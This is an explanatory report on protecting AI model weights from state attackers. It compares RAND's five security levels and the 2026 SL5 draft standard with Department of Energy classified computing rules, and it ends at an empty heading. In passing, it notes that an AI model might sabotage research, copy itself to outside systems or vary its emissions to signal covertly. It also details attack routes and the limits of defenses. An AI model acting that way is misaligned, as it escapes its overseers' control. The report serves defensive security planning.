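# Could US Department of Energy Classified Computing Protect AI Model Weights from State Attackers?

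## What is being compared, and why?

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained artificial intelligence (AI) model. Anyone who obtains a copy can run the model on their own machines without its maker's restrictions, which makes weights an attractive target for foreign intelligence services. RAND (2024), a US research organization, proposed five security levels for systems that hold weights. A system at the top level should withstand the top-priority operations of the most capable states. RAND judged that nobody could yet build such a system, and that building one would probably require help from the national security community.

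The US Department of Energy (DOE) belongs to that community. It designs and maintains the country's nuclear weapons and has kept their secrets on classified computers for decades. Since 2025, one of those computers, at Los Alamos National Laboratory, has also run OpenAI models. RAND's list of measures for the top level includes a completely isolated network and protection equivalent to what the government requires for Top Secret intelligence material, and DOE has long worked under rules of that kind. It is less clear how well those rules would protect model weights, because the rules were developed for a different kind of secret.

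### Model weights

A language model computes its answer from the input through a very long series of multiplications and additions. Training sets the numbers in that calculation, called weights, which hold the results of nearly everything a company spends on a model. RAND cites estimates of $78 million in training costs for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, not counting the training data and the research behind both.

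A thief who steals the weights skips all of that and, by RAND's account, needs only two more things to use them. One is computing power to run the model, which RAND estimated in 2024 to cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The other is the model's architecture, the plan of how the weights fit together. An engineer can memorize the architecture and leave with it, and a thief may be able to work it out from the weights.

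The maker of an AI model cannot disable a stolen copy of its weights the way the owner of a stolen password can make it useless by changing it. The copy works for as long as its holder has machines to run it on, and the maker can neither see nor refuse the holder's requests. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, and cites press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in early 2024.

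Like a weapon design, model weights can't be recalled once a rival has them. But weights are much larger. RAND describes leading models as taking up terabytes of storage and expects them to grow. Copying one terabyte takes a little over two hours over a connection of one gigabit per second, and about 93 days over a connection capped at one megabit per second. A two-megabyte document takes 16 seconds over the slower connection. An output-rate limit, which is a hardware cap on how fast data can leave the place where the weights are stored, therefore hinders the theft of weights far more than the theft of documents, and it gives the defender time to notice. It does not stop a person from copying the weights to a drive and walking out. Drives that hold several terabytes fit in a pocket, so the size of the weights helps only if the defender also controls the computers' ports and the building's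 exits.

Weights also differ from documents in how people use them. An engineer has to read a weapon drawing to work from it, but hardly anyone who uses a model needs to see its weights. RAND concludes that software can pass questions and answers between users and a model without ever giving them the weights. But companies sell access to their models online at all hours, and RAND treats that need for constant availability as a constraint on how far anyone can isolate a commercial model.

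### The Department of Energy and its laboratories

Three DOE laboratories design nuclear weapons and their components: Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore in California, and Sandia, whose main site is in New Mexico. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), an agency within DOE, oversees these laboratories and weapons plants such as Pantex in Texas. DOE's Office of Science oversees ten more laboratories, including Argonne, Oak Ridge and Lawrence Berkeley. Much of their research is open, but some of them also do classified work.

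Private organizations run all thirteen. According to the Department of Energy's July 2026 list, *DOE/NNSA Site Facility Management Contracts*, a company formed by the research institute Battelle, the University of California and Texas A&M University ran Los Alamos. A Honeywell company ran Sandia, and a group that included Bechtel and the University of California ran Livermore. The arrangement dates from the Manhattan Project, the wartime program that built the first atomic bombs. According to the DOE Office of Science's *Management & Operating (M&O) Contracts*, it arose because the government needed to recruit leading scientists quickly. Congress kept it in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946.

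DOE governs its sites through numbered directives, the most important of which it calls orders. An order binds a contractor through the contract, so the contract shows which orders apply. The contract for Fermilab, a physics laboratory near Chicago, has an appendix listing them, including the cybersecurity order that the Department of Energy (2024) issued in April 2024. If DOE cancels an order, the old requirements stay in force at a laboratory until its contract is changed.

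That detail matters more than usual now because two laboratories may, for a while, be working under different versions of the same rule. In August 2026 DOE revised or cancelled about 58 directives. Berkeley Lab's *Modernizing DOE Operating Directives Initiative* (2026) reports that 34 of them are in the laboratory's own contract and that adjusting local policies is expected to take weeks and months. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Modernizes National Laboratory Operations* (2026) presents the change as a way to give scientists more time for research while keeping security standards rigorous.

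A 1999 law lets NNSA's administrator set separate policies for the agency unless the Secretary of Energy disapproves them. NNSA has used that power to issue its own directive on baseline cybersecurity, dated April 2025. The directive entered the Los Alamos contract that July, according to a contract change published by the Department of Energy (2026). DOE's cybersecurity order is therefore only part of the rules that apply to computers at Los Alamos.

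### Classification and clearances

Under Executive Order 13526, which sets the US government's general classification system, information is Confidential if its disclosure could damage national security, Secret if the damage could be serious, and Top Secret if it could be exceptionally grave.

The Atomic Energy Act protects information about nuclear weapons and related matters under a category called Restricted Data. This category is separate from the three classification levels, so a document can be both Secret and Restricted Data. A related category, Formerly Restricted Data, mostly covers the military use of nuclear weapons and is still classified despite its name.

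A clearance is the government's decision, after an investigation of someone's background, that the person may have access to secrets up to a certain level. DOE grants two of its own, called Q and L. The Department of Energy's *Control of Nuclear Weapon Data* (2026), an order from August, sets out which kinds of weapon data each one opens:

| Kind of nuclear weapon data | Q clearance | L clearance |
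|---|---|---|
| Confidential, either category | Yes | Yes |
| Secret, Formerly Restricted Data | Yes | Yes |
| Secret, Restricted Data | Yes | No |
| Top Secret, either category | Yes | No |
| Critical weapon design information | Yes | No |

A clearance only makes a person eligible for access. The same order also requires a need to know, meaning that the person's work calls for the specific information. Some of the most sensitive weapon data is in categories called Sigmas, which require further authorization. An engineer with a Q clearance can therefore work at Livermore for an entire career without seeing most of the information the laboratory holds.

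Sensitive Compartmented Information (SCI), which is intelligence information that needs separate approval beyond a clearance, falls under yet another system. According to a February order from the Department of Energy (2026), the responsibilities of DOE's intelligence office extend from headquarters to the laboratories. That office approves the operation of any DOE computer that handles SCI, under rules from the intelligence agencies. So RAND's top level requires protection equivalent to Top Secret and SCI, a stricter regime than the word "classified" implies.

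### Classified computers and networks

US law calls the government computers that matter most to defense and intelligence "national security systems." The Department of Energy's cybersecurity order includes in this group systems used for intelligence, codes and code-breaking, military command and weapons, along with every classified DOE system. Some national security systems are unclassified, but they are also subject to the stricter rules that come with the label. A government-wide committee writes many of these rules, and the director of the National Security Agency can issue binding directives to a system's owner.

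A classified network is not necessarily isolated. An isolated, or air-gapped, network has no connection to outside networks, but many classified networks stretch across the country. SIPRNet, the Defense Department's network for Secret information, links a large number of sites, though DOE's order on weapon data bars the Sigma categories from it. The same order permits secure transmission of weapon data, up to Top Secret, between two points over certified equipment. A network can therefore satisfy the rules for Top Secret data and still have a line running out of the building, whereas RAND's top level calls for complete isolation except in production use, where the model serves its users.

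Isolation is a strong defense with known ways around it. RAND lists 38 methods an attacker could use to reach weights, including digital access to air-gapped networks. Others need no network link, such as a planted portable device, compromised equipment from a supplier, or a bribed employee.

Data still has to get in and out of such places. Staff can carry it on approved media, or the site can install a cross-domain solution, a controlled device that passes selected data between networks of different classification. For example, a Secret network might use one to receive weather data from an unclassified network while sending nothing back. DOE's cybersecurity order requires an inventory of these devices. Each one is a deliberate opening, so a network that has one is isolated only to the extent that the device works as intended.

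### A measure required and an attacker stopped

Whether a rule requires a measure and whether a system with that measure stops a particular attacker are separate questions. Suppose a rule bars unauthorized devices from a computer room, and an inspector finds the lockers, searches and log in order. RAND points out that a USB cable costing $180 can give its owner full remote control of a device. If one arrives in a box of approved parts, the attacker has a foothold in the room even though the staff followed the procedures.

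The Department of Energy defines authorization as a senior federal official's decision to let a system run and explicitly accept the risk, given an agreed set of controls. Authorization therefore means that an official found the remaining risk tolerable, not necessarily that anyone has shown the system would withstand a hostile intelligence service. The order also allows exceptions, so some sites may lack a measure it requires.

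RAND's scale has a similar gap. RAND defines each level by the attacker that a system can withstand, then gives a benchmark list of measures that a system at that level would be expected to have. It describes these lists as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime." The experts it consulted disagreed sharply about the upper levels. Some thought the measures for level 3 would be enough against anyone, while others held that no system could seriously hinder a leading state that had made the target a priority. Implementing every measure on the level 5 list would not settle that dispute. A missing measure does not prove that a system is weak either, since RAND allows that an organization may reach the same goal by other means.

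Outsiders also cannot read much of the relevant material, because it is secret or unpublished. DOE publishes its orders but not its system security plans, which describe how a given computer meets those orders. Many of NNSA's own documents are not public either. The Department of Energy's *Safeguards and Security Program* (2026), one of the August orders, probably puts more of the rules out of public view. It replaces eight earlier orders and moves away from uniform prescriptions toward security plans that each site writes and a federal official approves. An approved plan has the force of a DOE order, so the public cannot read some of the binding rules at a weapons laboratory.

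The remaining evidence is uneven. A published rule establishes what a laboratory must do. An event, such as a breach, an audit finding or a criminal case, establishes what happened at one place and time. It may not be typical, since many of the national security experts RAND spoke to said that the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Everything else is inference. For instance, it is plausible that Los Alamos protects its most sensitive machines more strictly than the published orders require, but no public document confirms it. Any claim about DOE's defenses has to make clear whether it rests on a rule, an event or an inference. A measure missing from the orders counts as unknown, because an unpublished plan may include it.

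## What does each of RAND's five security levels require?

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at RAND, pairs each security level's attacker with a benchmark list of measures. The levels are cumulative, so a level 5 system must also have everything on the lists for levels 1 to 4. The researchers started with the attackers and then worked out the measures, and the choices they made in doing so affect how far anyone can rely on the lists.

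### Five classes of attacker

Each class, from OC1 to OC5, describes a single operation by its number of people, duration, budget and starting point. A leading intelligence service can run operations in more than one class because it saves its best people and largest budgets for a few targets.

| Class | People | Time | Budget for the operation | Starting point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateurs | One, with limited security expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure and no access |
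| OC2, opportunistic professionals | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure, no access |
| OC3, crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major hacking infrastructure, no access (an insider has far fewer resources but real access) |
| OC4, standard operations by leading states | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state powers, such as legal cover and interception of communications |
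| OC5, top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000, with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State powers, plus infrastructure and access that took decades to build |

The two classes of state attackers include hackers, people who recruit human sources, and specialists in physical operations. RAND puts insiders in the same class as crime syndicates because defending against either takes a similar investment, although the measures only partly overlap.

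The budgets cover only the operation itself, and a state can reuse tools it already owns. A zero-day, a software flaw that the maker does not yet know about, sells for between $10,000 and $2.5 million, but a state that bought one for an earlier target pays little to use it again. RAND warns that adding up market prices therefore overstates what an attack costs a state.

The most capable states can run more than 100 operations a year at the OC4 scale but only a handful at OC5. Level 5 is thus for an organization whose weights would be among a leading state's few most important targets. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up RAND report, reprinted all five definitions unchanged in July 2026. The definitions compare an operation to the work of a given number of skilled people, so an attacker with capable AI agents could presumably reach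 a higher class with a smaller staff.

### Scoring the ways in

RAND drew its 38 attack routes from published work and interviews with experts, who numbered 32 according to its methods chapter and 31 according to its conclusion. Of the 32, six were government specialists in national security, six were prominent figures in the security industry and two were experts on insider threats. Fourteen worked at leading AI companies, and four others had previously. RAND included a route if there was evidence of its use in a real attack, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that had never become public.

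The attack routes fall into nine categories, only some of which are hacking in the usual sense. Attackers can run unauthorized code, steal credentials, break the access controls, or bypass them. They can use attacks specific to AI, such as working out the weights from a model's answers. They can also reach data or networks that seem inaccessible, enter the building, compromise a supplier, or recruit or coerce people.

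The experts scored each route from 1 to 5 for each class of attacker. A score of 1 means a single operation has at most a 20 percent chance of success, and each further point adds 20 percentage points, so a 5 means more than 80 percent. RAND assumes the target is an average technology company with level 1 security, plus any particular defense the route is meant to defeat. An attack counts as successful if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if other steps remain. The published scores are rough averages of the experts' opinions, and most experts commented on only a minority of the routes.

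RAND then put each defense on the list for the lowest level whose attacker scores above 1 on the route it counters. Bribery, for example, scores 1 for OC1 and OC2 but 4 for OC3, so defenses against it start at level 3. Planting a trained agent as a job candidate scores 1 for every class up to OC3 and 3 for OC4, so the rule puts defenses against it at level 4. The experts adjusted the lists in further rounds, partly because some measures depend on others.

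An attack with a score of 1 can still succeed. If a route has a 10 percent chance of success per attempt, ten independent attempts would succeed at least once about 65 percent of the time. RAND acknowledges that many attempts raise the total risk, but its scores, and therefore its placement rule, are based on a single operation.

Eight routes score 1 for every attacker up to OC3 and higher for both state classes. A ninth, military takeover, scores above 1 only for OC5. The scores in this table come from Nevo and colleagues:

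| Route | What the attacker does | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional backdoor | Hides a flaw in a security product or standard | 2 | 2 |
| Model extraction | Works out the weights from the model's answers | 2 | 3 |
| Side channel | Reads signals that equipment leaks, such as radio emissions | 2 | 3 |
| Evasion of physical access controls | Gets past locks and badge readers | 3 | 5 |
| Penetration of hardware security | Defeats a device built to resist tampering | 2 | 3 |
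| Armed break-in | Enters by force | 2 | 4 |
| Candidate placement | Trains an agent who then gets a job there | 3 | 5 |
| Organizational leverage | Gains a hold over the organization, for example as an investor | 3 | 5 |
| Military takeover | Seizes the site | 1 | 2 |

Better software does little against most of these threats. A company could have flawless code and still hire a foreign agent or take money from an investor who works for a foreign government.

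In the scores from Nevo and colleagues, OC5 attackers rate highly on almost all 38 routes, with a 5 on 20 of them, including all five that work through people. Digital access to an air-gapped network gets a 4, meaning the experts gave a top-priority operation a 60 to 80 percent chance of getting in at an otherwise average company. By these estimates, an air gap would probably not stop an OC5 attacker without many other measures.

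### Levels 1 and 2: ordinary good practice

Level 1 is roughly the security a careful company gets from a modern cloud provider. Staff log in with a second factor, and the company installs updates within about two weeks and encrypts the stored weights. RAND considers this enough only against the most trivial attackers.

Level 2 applies the same fundamentals across the whole company. Weights stay on servers, not laptops. Staff need a physical security key for sensitive work, an accredited outside firm tests the defenses, and a qualified team is on call at all hours. Level 2 does not cover insiders, although RAND counts them among the biggest risks to a system at that level.

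### Level 3: limiting what insiders can do

Insiders are part of the threat at level 3, so even authorized staff can no longer read the weights directly. RAND recommends three ways for them to work with a model without being able to copy it, and lets the security team reject any of these methods or add others.

A company can build a software interface that allows only a few operations. In everyday use, the interface takes in text and returns the model's answer. For fine-tuning (further training of a finished model), researchers can send inputs forward through the model and corrections back through it, but they see only what comes out at either end. Security staff have to review such an interface closely, because a script can copy all the weights through a seemingly harmless function that returns one weight per request. An interface that lets an engineer choose any formula for measuring the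 model's errors can also leak the weights.

A company can instead let researchers run any code they like on a server that caps how much data comes out. RAND suggests limiting total output to less than 1 percent of the size of the weights per year, and gives the example of a server that releases at most 400 kilobytes an hour. At that rate, copying out a one-terabyte model would take about 285 years. In a looser version, each approved researcher gets one gigabyte of output a month, with a hard limit of perhaps 50 accounts. One researcher would need 83 years to copy out a terabyte, but an attacker who controlled all 50 accounts would need 20 months.

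The real margin is smaller, because a thief doesn't need every bit. Models still perform decently when each weight is stored in only four bits. Many models also consist of partly separate "experts," so a quarter of the weights might be enough to give a thief dangerous capabilities. RAND therefore advises setting limits as though the weights were at least ten times smaller. On that basis, the 50 accounts could steal the essential part of a one-terabyte model in two months. The 1 percent cap would prevent this if it applied to all the accounts combined and were calculated from the reduced size.

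The third way is an isolated network. Researchers can do anything with the weights there, because no connection leads out and security staff keep storage devices from entering or leaving the room. The approach assumes that people can carry very little out in their heads or on paper. RAND considers it promising for work that needs the most freedom, but expensive and hard to scale.

The benchmark also allows at most 100 people to access the capped server, 50 to access the isolated network and 20 to copy the weights. Each full copy needs approval from several people, including a senior executive such as the head of security. These limits would disrupt normal work at an AI company. RAND notes that popular software for debugging models and studying their inner workings gives users full access to the weights, which none of the three approaches allows in that form.

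Most of the other level 3 measures also assume that an attacker may already be inside. At least two people must approve any change to sensitive code. Employees get background checks, and those with access to the weights get extensive screening every six months. An elite outside team is given the source code and employee logins and tries to break in. The security team needs at least two dozen people, or 5 percent of the company's staff if that is more.

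Level 3 is also the first level to require independent security layers. RAND calls a layer independent if it should hold even when every other layer has failed completely. For example, if a company counts its restricted interface and its output cap as two layers, the cap has to work even when an attacker fully controls the interface. Testers attack each layer separately, and if one fails, they count the whole system as failed. Level 3 requires two independent layers, level 4 four, and level 5 eight. The number grows because a state may hold many zero-days at once, and each could defeat a layer without warning.

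### Level 4: putting the protection in hardware

At level 4, RAND no longer relies on software or general-purpose hardware at the most critical points. Weights may exist only inside protected setups that are physically separate from everything else. A setup can be a single machine or an entire data center. Every connection to the outside passes through simple, specialized hardware that cannot run arbitrary code. Staff remove unneeded parts, such as cameras, speakers and Wi-Fi antennas, and either remove USB ports or fill them with epoxy. RAND suspects that standard cloud services cannot meet these requirements.

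At level 3, the output limit applies only to the researchers' capped server, but at level 4 it covers every network connection out of the protected setup. The level 4 limit must also be physical, such as a cable with limited bandwidth, so that an attacker who takes over the software cannot raise it. RAND suggests limiting total output to about 5 percent of the size of the weights per year, but says that setting the figure accurately needs more research.

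For a one-terabyte model, a limit of 5 percent a year allows 50 gigabytes, or about 13 kilobits per second. At roughly four bytes per token, that is around 400 tokens of text per second. A small research group could work within that limit, but a company that serves millions of people could not, unless it ran many setups and defended the copy of the weights in each one. The limit may also be too high, because if the useful part of the weights is a tenth of their full size, all of it could leak out in two years.

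Confidential computing covers the moment when ordinary encryption stops helping. A processor normally has to decrypt data before it can compute with it, so someone who controls the machine can read the data at that point. With confidential computing, a shielded part of the chip decrypts the weights inside itself and does the calculation there. RAND adds conditions that the technology does not guarantee on its own:

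- The shielded area generates the encryption key and never releases it.
- Only code that reviewers have audited and signed may run there, and it may output nothing but the model's answers.
- The shield has to resist physical attacks as well as software attacks.

In 2024, the versions available for AI chips failed the last condition, and RAND listed the whole measure with the words "when available."

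Controls on buildings and people are also tighter. Neither one person nor two people together can reach the machines without further approval. Phones, laptops and USB sticks are not allowed near them. A change to the code that handles the weights must wait at least 24 hours, so that an attacker who controls several employees' computers cannot propose and approve it overnight. RAND wants a program for people with direct access to the weights that is comparable to the US Personnel Reliability Program, which the military uses to screen people who work with nuclear weapons. The company also vets its investors, because an investor can press it to weaken its defenses.

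The security team grows to about 100 people and can veto product decisions. At least ten of them have hands-on experience with the operations of capable states, in both attack and defense. Inside the protected setup, the team's testers place software that keeps trying to copy itself out to the internet, so they can find any hole in the isolation before an attacker does.

### Level 5: isolation, suppliers and Top Secret rules

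RAND defines level 5 more cautiously than the other levels. A level 4 system "can likely thwart" most operations of the kind it is meant to stop, while a level 5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most top-priority operations.

The benchmark adds 17 measures to those of the lower levels. The most important one concerns where the weights are kept, and RAND allows two arrangements. One is a completely isolated network. Information rarely leaves it, and only after several people have reviewed and approved the transfer. Staff carry the information out in encrypted form on media that are easy to destroy and hold at most a hundredth of the weights. A total of no more than 50 gigabytes may leave the network each month.

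That monthly total would let 600 gigabytes out in a year, and the useful part of a one-terabyte model might fit into two months' allowance. Protecting a model of that size therefore depends on reviewers who can recognize weights hidden among legitimate files. The limit protects larger models better, since a ten-terabyte model would take ten times as long to steal.

The other arrangement lets a model answer outside users. It is based on the hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that stores an encryption key and uses it on request but never releases it. Organizations that vouch for websites protect their most important keys in a similar way. RAND wants a version that stores the weights, with hardware that lets it run and fine-tune the model but not output the weights. RAND calls this far more robust than its other approaches, because no person or group could reach the weights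 except through a few fixed operations. Such devices did not exist for large AI models in 2024. The specification also mistakenly asks for level 6 of a federal standard for cryptographic devices that has only four levels.

Rules for suppliers get stricter from level to level. At level 3, any supplier whose staff, code or services could reach sensitive material has to be as secure as the company itself. RAND's concern extends to air conditioning, since the attackers who stole customer data from the retailer Target first broke into a heating and cooling contractor that had access to Target's network. At level 4, someone has to audit the source code of all hardware, including AI chips and network cards, which RAND called a particularly large gap. Popular machine learning software would probably fail the software review at this level because it depends on so many other programs. At level 5, software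 and hardware must come from the organization itself or an extremely reliable source.

Several of the other additions are about spying at close range or about what happens in an emergency:

- Everyone who enters works under supervision, and inspectors check devices rigorously and routinely.
- The system adds noise or delays to hide the signals that equipment leaks, and the model takes the same time to answer whatever the question, so that delays reveal nothing.
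- Engineers prove mathematically that key hardware components behave as designed.
- No one can recover a lost encryption key, because any method of recovery would also be a way in.
- Staff may not plug an outside device into the isolated network, even to fix a critical failure.
- The organization protects its executives and the people who handle sensitive material.

The level 5 requirement most relevant to DOE, protection equivalent to the rules for Top Secret and SCI material, is one of 17 and is listed under standard compliance. Levels 3 and 4 also refer to outside standards: level 3 to the rules for contractors who handle sensitive but unclassified government information, and level 4 to FedRAMP High, a demanding set of US government requirements for cloud services. Each standard is only one of its level's requirements, so a facility could satisfy the rules for Top Secret and SCI material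 and still lack something else on the level 5 list, such as eight independent layers or a constant answering time.

RAND's five levels protect only the weights, so an organization that reached level 5 could still lose the methods that produced them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues built a parallel set of five levels for what they call algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how behind AI models, and found these insights harder to defend than weights. An organization can keep weight files in one place, but know-how is in code, documents and people's heads, and someone can reveal it in a short conversation. Protecting it requires the appropriate weight security level plus further measures, which at the top level could include a ban on travel for researchers and possibly living quarters on site.

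### Where the experts disagreed

The 2024 experts largely agreed on levels 1 and 2, and at level 3 they argued mostly about details. They split sharply over the upper levels, and their scores reflect this. RAND reports that opinions about what OC4 and OC5 attackers can do varied much more than opinions about less capable attackers, especially on side channels and on states' access to large numbers of zero-days. This is a serious weakness for anyone using the scale to judge a defense against a state, because the scale is least certain about state attackers.

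Experts disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number falls sharply, for example to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified. RAND argues that restricted interfaces can ease much of the conflict, because researchers who can do their work without reading the weights don't need direct access. Level 3 follows this approach by setting limits of 100, 50 and 20 people, depending on how much each group can do.

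Experts disagreed just as sharply about output limits. Supporters called them an extremely useful defense that need not interfere with legitimate work. Critics said they do not work and would badly harm legitimate use. Each side has a case, depending on how many people use the model. A tight cap makes a large model very slow to steal and suits a laboratory with a few hundred users, but it would severely restrict a public service.

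The experts also agreed more readily on which measures to include than on which matter most. The most controversial items at levels 4 and 5 were those that would do the most harm to productivity, collaboration and workplace culture. The experts overwhelmingly agreed on the value of modern, well-run basic infrastructure, which lets a security team see and control what happens on its systems. They agreed as strongly on confidential computing, which they saw as a major improvement within reach in the near term. They increasingly agreed that insiders are a serious threat.

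Level 5 was out of reach in 2024 partly because some of its measures did not exist yet, though RAND had left out any that would need new research or might not work at all. The biggest obstacle was protecting a model that serves users over the internet, which no one could then do against the most capable attackers. RAND (2024) estimated that developing and installing the critical measures might take around five years, and doubted that anyone would do so unprompted. RAND's list of measures also left many details open, and a group called the SL5 Task Force began to fill them in with a draft standard in March 2026.

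## How does the 2026 draft standard specify level 5, and how close are AI companies?

The SL5 Task Force started work in March 2025 as a nonprofit project within the Institute for Security and Technology, a US policy organization. A year later its leaders, Lisa Thiergart and Philip Reiner, and four co-authors published version 0.1 of a standard for level 5, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), drawing on about 100 specialists from AI companies, government and data center operators. They thank the security chief of OpenAI, several Anthropic security staff and Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity director of the National Security Agency (NSA), but note that being thanked does not imply endorsement.

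The Task Force wants companies to be able to reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to, but it does not expect them to adopt it now. The draft therefore concentrates on work that takes years, such as constructing facilities, influencing chip designs and building up a vetted staff.

The draft is mainly concerned with companies whose models are close to doing AI research without human help. Such models would be worth more as researchers than as products, and a rival state would have strong reasons to steal or sabotage them. The draft therefore covers more than RAND's scale does. It calls for protecting research code, training data and model outputs as well as weights, and for guarding against tampering and disruption as well as theft. Thiergart and colleagues also expect that an AI model might try to sabotage research or copy itself to outside systems,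 but they leave measures specific to that threat for later versions.

### Additions to a government catalog

The draft is an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, the US government's catalog of security controls, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains. Many entries in the catalog have blanks for each organization to fill in. For example, one entry requires two people to approve certain actions, which the organization chooses. The draft applies this rule to operations on protected models and on the encryption keys that guard them, and adds that one of the two people must come from the most heavily vetted group of staff. Another entry requires organizations to prevent data from leaking out, and the draft requires them to do this with a physical cap on bandwidth.

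The overlay is only partial. Thiergart and colleagues plan to build the full version on Impact Level 6, the Defense Department's baseline for cloud systems that hold Secret information, and to map the two onto each other in later revisions. Impact Level 6 already incorporates FedRAMP High, which RAND refers to at level 4, and a set of control requirements for national security systems. Under this plan, the Secret baseline is a starting point for level 5, and a system that met only that baseline would still lack the measures in the draft.

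Official approval to hold Secret data therefore does not show that a computer has reached level 5, whether it belongs to a cloud company or to DOE. The plan is less informative about systems approved for Top Secret or SCI material, which must meet stricter rules. The draft's requirements for buildings start from that stricter regime, using the intelligence agencies' standard for SCI rooms.

### The network and the Weight Enclaves

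The draft describes two nested zones. The outer zone, called the SL5 Network, holds what a company needs to develop, train and use its protected models internally. It has no connection to any outside network, but it can span several sites, such as a data center and an office in San Francisco, with encrypted links between them. The inner zone consists of Weight Enclaves, the only places where systems may access protected weights. Each enclave must fit within a single facility, and no network link may run directly from one enclave to another.

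Suppose a researcher in San Francisco wants a protected model to design an experiment. The researcher sends the request from a terminal in a shielded room. It travels to the data center through two encryption devices in a row, made by different companies so that a flaw in one does not expose the traffic. The request then enters a Weight Enclave, where the model writes an answer. A hardware cap limits how much data can leave the enclave. Any code the model writes for the experiment runs on a confined machine in the outer zone, away from the weights.

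Only code that the company has tested and cryptographically signed may run inside an enclave, and nobody may program there interactively. The rules for the outer zone are looser so that research can move quickly. People and models can run code there that has not passed full human review, as long as it stays on confined machines with few privileges.

The cap is meant to protect the weights even if every other defense fails and nobody notices the theft. It works only if the weights are much larger than the outputs that legitimately cross the boundary. Otherwise, Thiergart and colleagues say, a company needs other controls. They suggest ways to save bandwidth, such as removing a model's intermediate reasoning from its answers or sending out only a plan that a weaker model can carry out. They give no figure for the cap, though RAND did, and tell companies to set it according to the size of the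 model and the threat. Two companies could therefore both follow the draft and have very different margins of safety.

Anything too large for the cap has to move between enclaves on encrypted physical media. This may rule out training one model across several data centers, because that requires exchanging very large amounts of data. The draft's only suggestion, which it labels speculative, is for sites to exchange updates once a day on physical media.

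The isolation is also incomplete. The outer network has no link to the internet, but its lines leave the building and may cross the country. A state that broke both encryption devices would be inside the outer zone, which holds research code and many model outputs, but it would still have to get past the cap to reach the weights. Because the outer network contains no publicly accessible systems, a company that followed the draft could not use it to serve a protected model to customers. RAND's benchmark for level 5 does allow serving customers, using hardware that did not yet exist in 2024.

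### Rooms, racks and people

All equipment on the network, including the terminals, must be in a Red Zone, a room built to requirements adapted from part of ICD 705, the intelligence agencies' standard. The walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken, soundproofed barrier, with no windows unless a safety code requires them. People enter through a pair of interlocking doors that keep anyone from following an authorized person in. Wireless devices, cameras and microphones are banned. Guards must respond to an alarm within 5 minutes if sensitive material is lying open in the room, or within 15 if it is in approved containers.

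The room also has TEMPEST shielding, which blocks the radio signals that equipment leaks. Racks that process protected models need a further enclosure that weakens signals by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their power, at frequencies from 1 kilohertz to 10 gigahertz. The shielding guards against eavesdroppers and against an advanced model that might vary its own emissions to communicate in secret.

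Network traffic from an enclave must run through hardened, alarmed conduit once it leaves the Red Zone, even though it is already encrypted. The usual rules for SCI rooms require such conduit only for unencrypted traffic. The conduit is practical between neighboring buildings, but it is unclear how the requirement would apply to an answer sent to an office in another state.

The draft standard uses five tiers of staff vetting instead of government clearances. Each higher tier requires more frequent rescreening, from every 18 months at the lowest to every 13 months at the highest.

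| Tier | Checks | What the person agrees to |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Detailed disclosure form, periodic criminal checks, account audits | A standard nondisclosure agreement and monitoring |
| SenL-3 | Disclosure form, closer monitoring | Reporting foreign contacts, limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Adds verified interviews with the person and with references | Giving notice of travel, dual approval for sensitive operations |
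| SenL-5, custodians of the weights | The same interviews, with intensive monitoring | Special procedures for custodians, restrictions after leaving the job |

Only SenL-5 staff may enter a Red Zone without an escort, and even SenL-4 staff must be escorted continuously. A two-person rule also applies at all times. Every terminal on the outer network is in a Red Zone, so the draft, read literally, requires every researcher who uses one to have either an escort or SenL-5 status, which is meant for a small group of custodians. The draft does not resolve this problem.

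### What private companies cannot match

Thiergart and colleagues describe the tiers as the closest that private companies can feasibly come to government clearances, and they doubt that this is enough. A company can copy the government's questionnaire, but it can check the answers only against sources legally available to private firms. Privacy laws in California and Illinois may limit how closely it can monitor employees. The draft also offers no equivalent way to screen staff who are not US citizens.

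Government clearances would not be an easy substitute. In *Security*, a May 2025 talk, Thiergart (2025) called the US clearance process too slow for the AI industry and noted that many of the industry's technical staff are not US citizens, including some in positions that companies could not easily refill. According to the law and policy site Just Security, a June 2026 presidential memorandum directed the Pentagon, DOE and the intelligence agencies to form partnerships with willing AI companies to secure the most advanced models, and listed help with vetting staff as one possible form of partnership.

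Private companies also lack access to some equipment. Only the government and its contractors can obtain the strongest encryption devices, which the NSA certifies as Type 1. The draft instead specifies devices that meet level 3 of FIPS 140-3, the federal standard for cryptographic modules, and lists as an open question whether that is enough against a leading state. The Trusted Foundry program, which supplies chips from approved makers, is also closed to companies without government contracts.

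The last difference is who approves the rooms. An outside government authority accredits a normal SCI room, while under the draft the company's own chief security officer or site security manager accredits it. Thiergart and colleagues ask whether private self-certification gives any meaningful assurance. At a DOE laboratory, staff can hold federal clearances, and a federal official decides whether a classified computer may run. The laboratories' operators are government contractors, so they can presumably obtain Type 1 devices. DOE has its clearest advantage over an AI company on these parts of the draft.

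Government help would not settle two of the draft's other open questions. One is how to detect poisoned data, which an attacker plants to make a model misbehave when it trains on or reads the data. The draft requires companies to hold all outside data in a physically separate staging area until software has screened it, and to have people review what the software flags. Yet Thiergart and colleagues concede that the best available detection methods do not work against sophisticated attackers.

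It is also unclear whether any long-distance link can withstand attacks by a leading state, even with several certified encryption devices in a row. If none can, training across distant sites would become much harder or impossible, and the draft would presumably have to stop allowing remote offices.

### Gaps in today's AI chips

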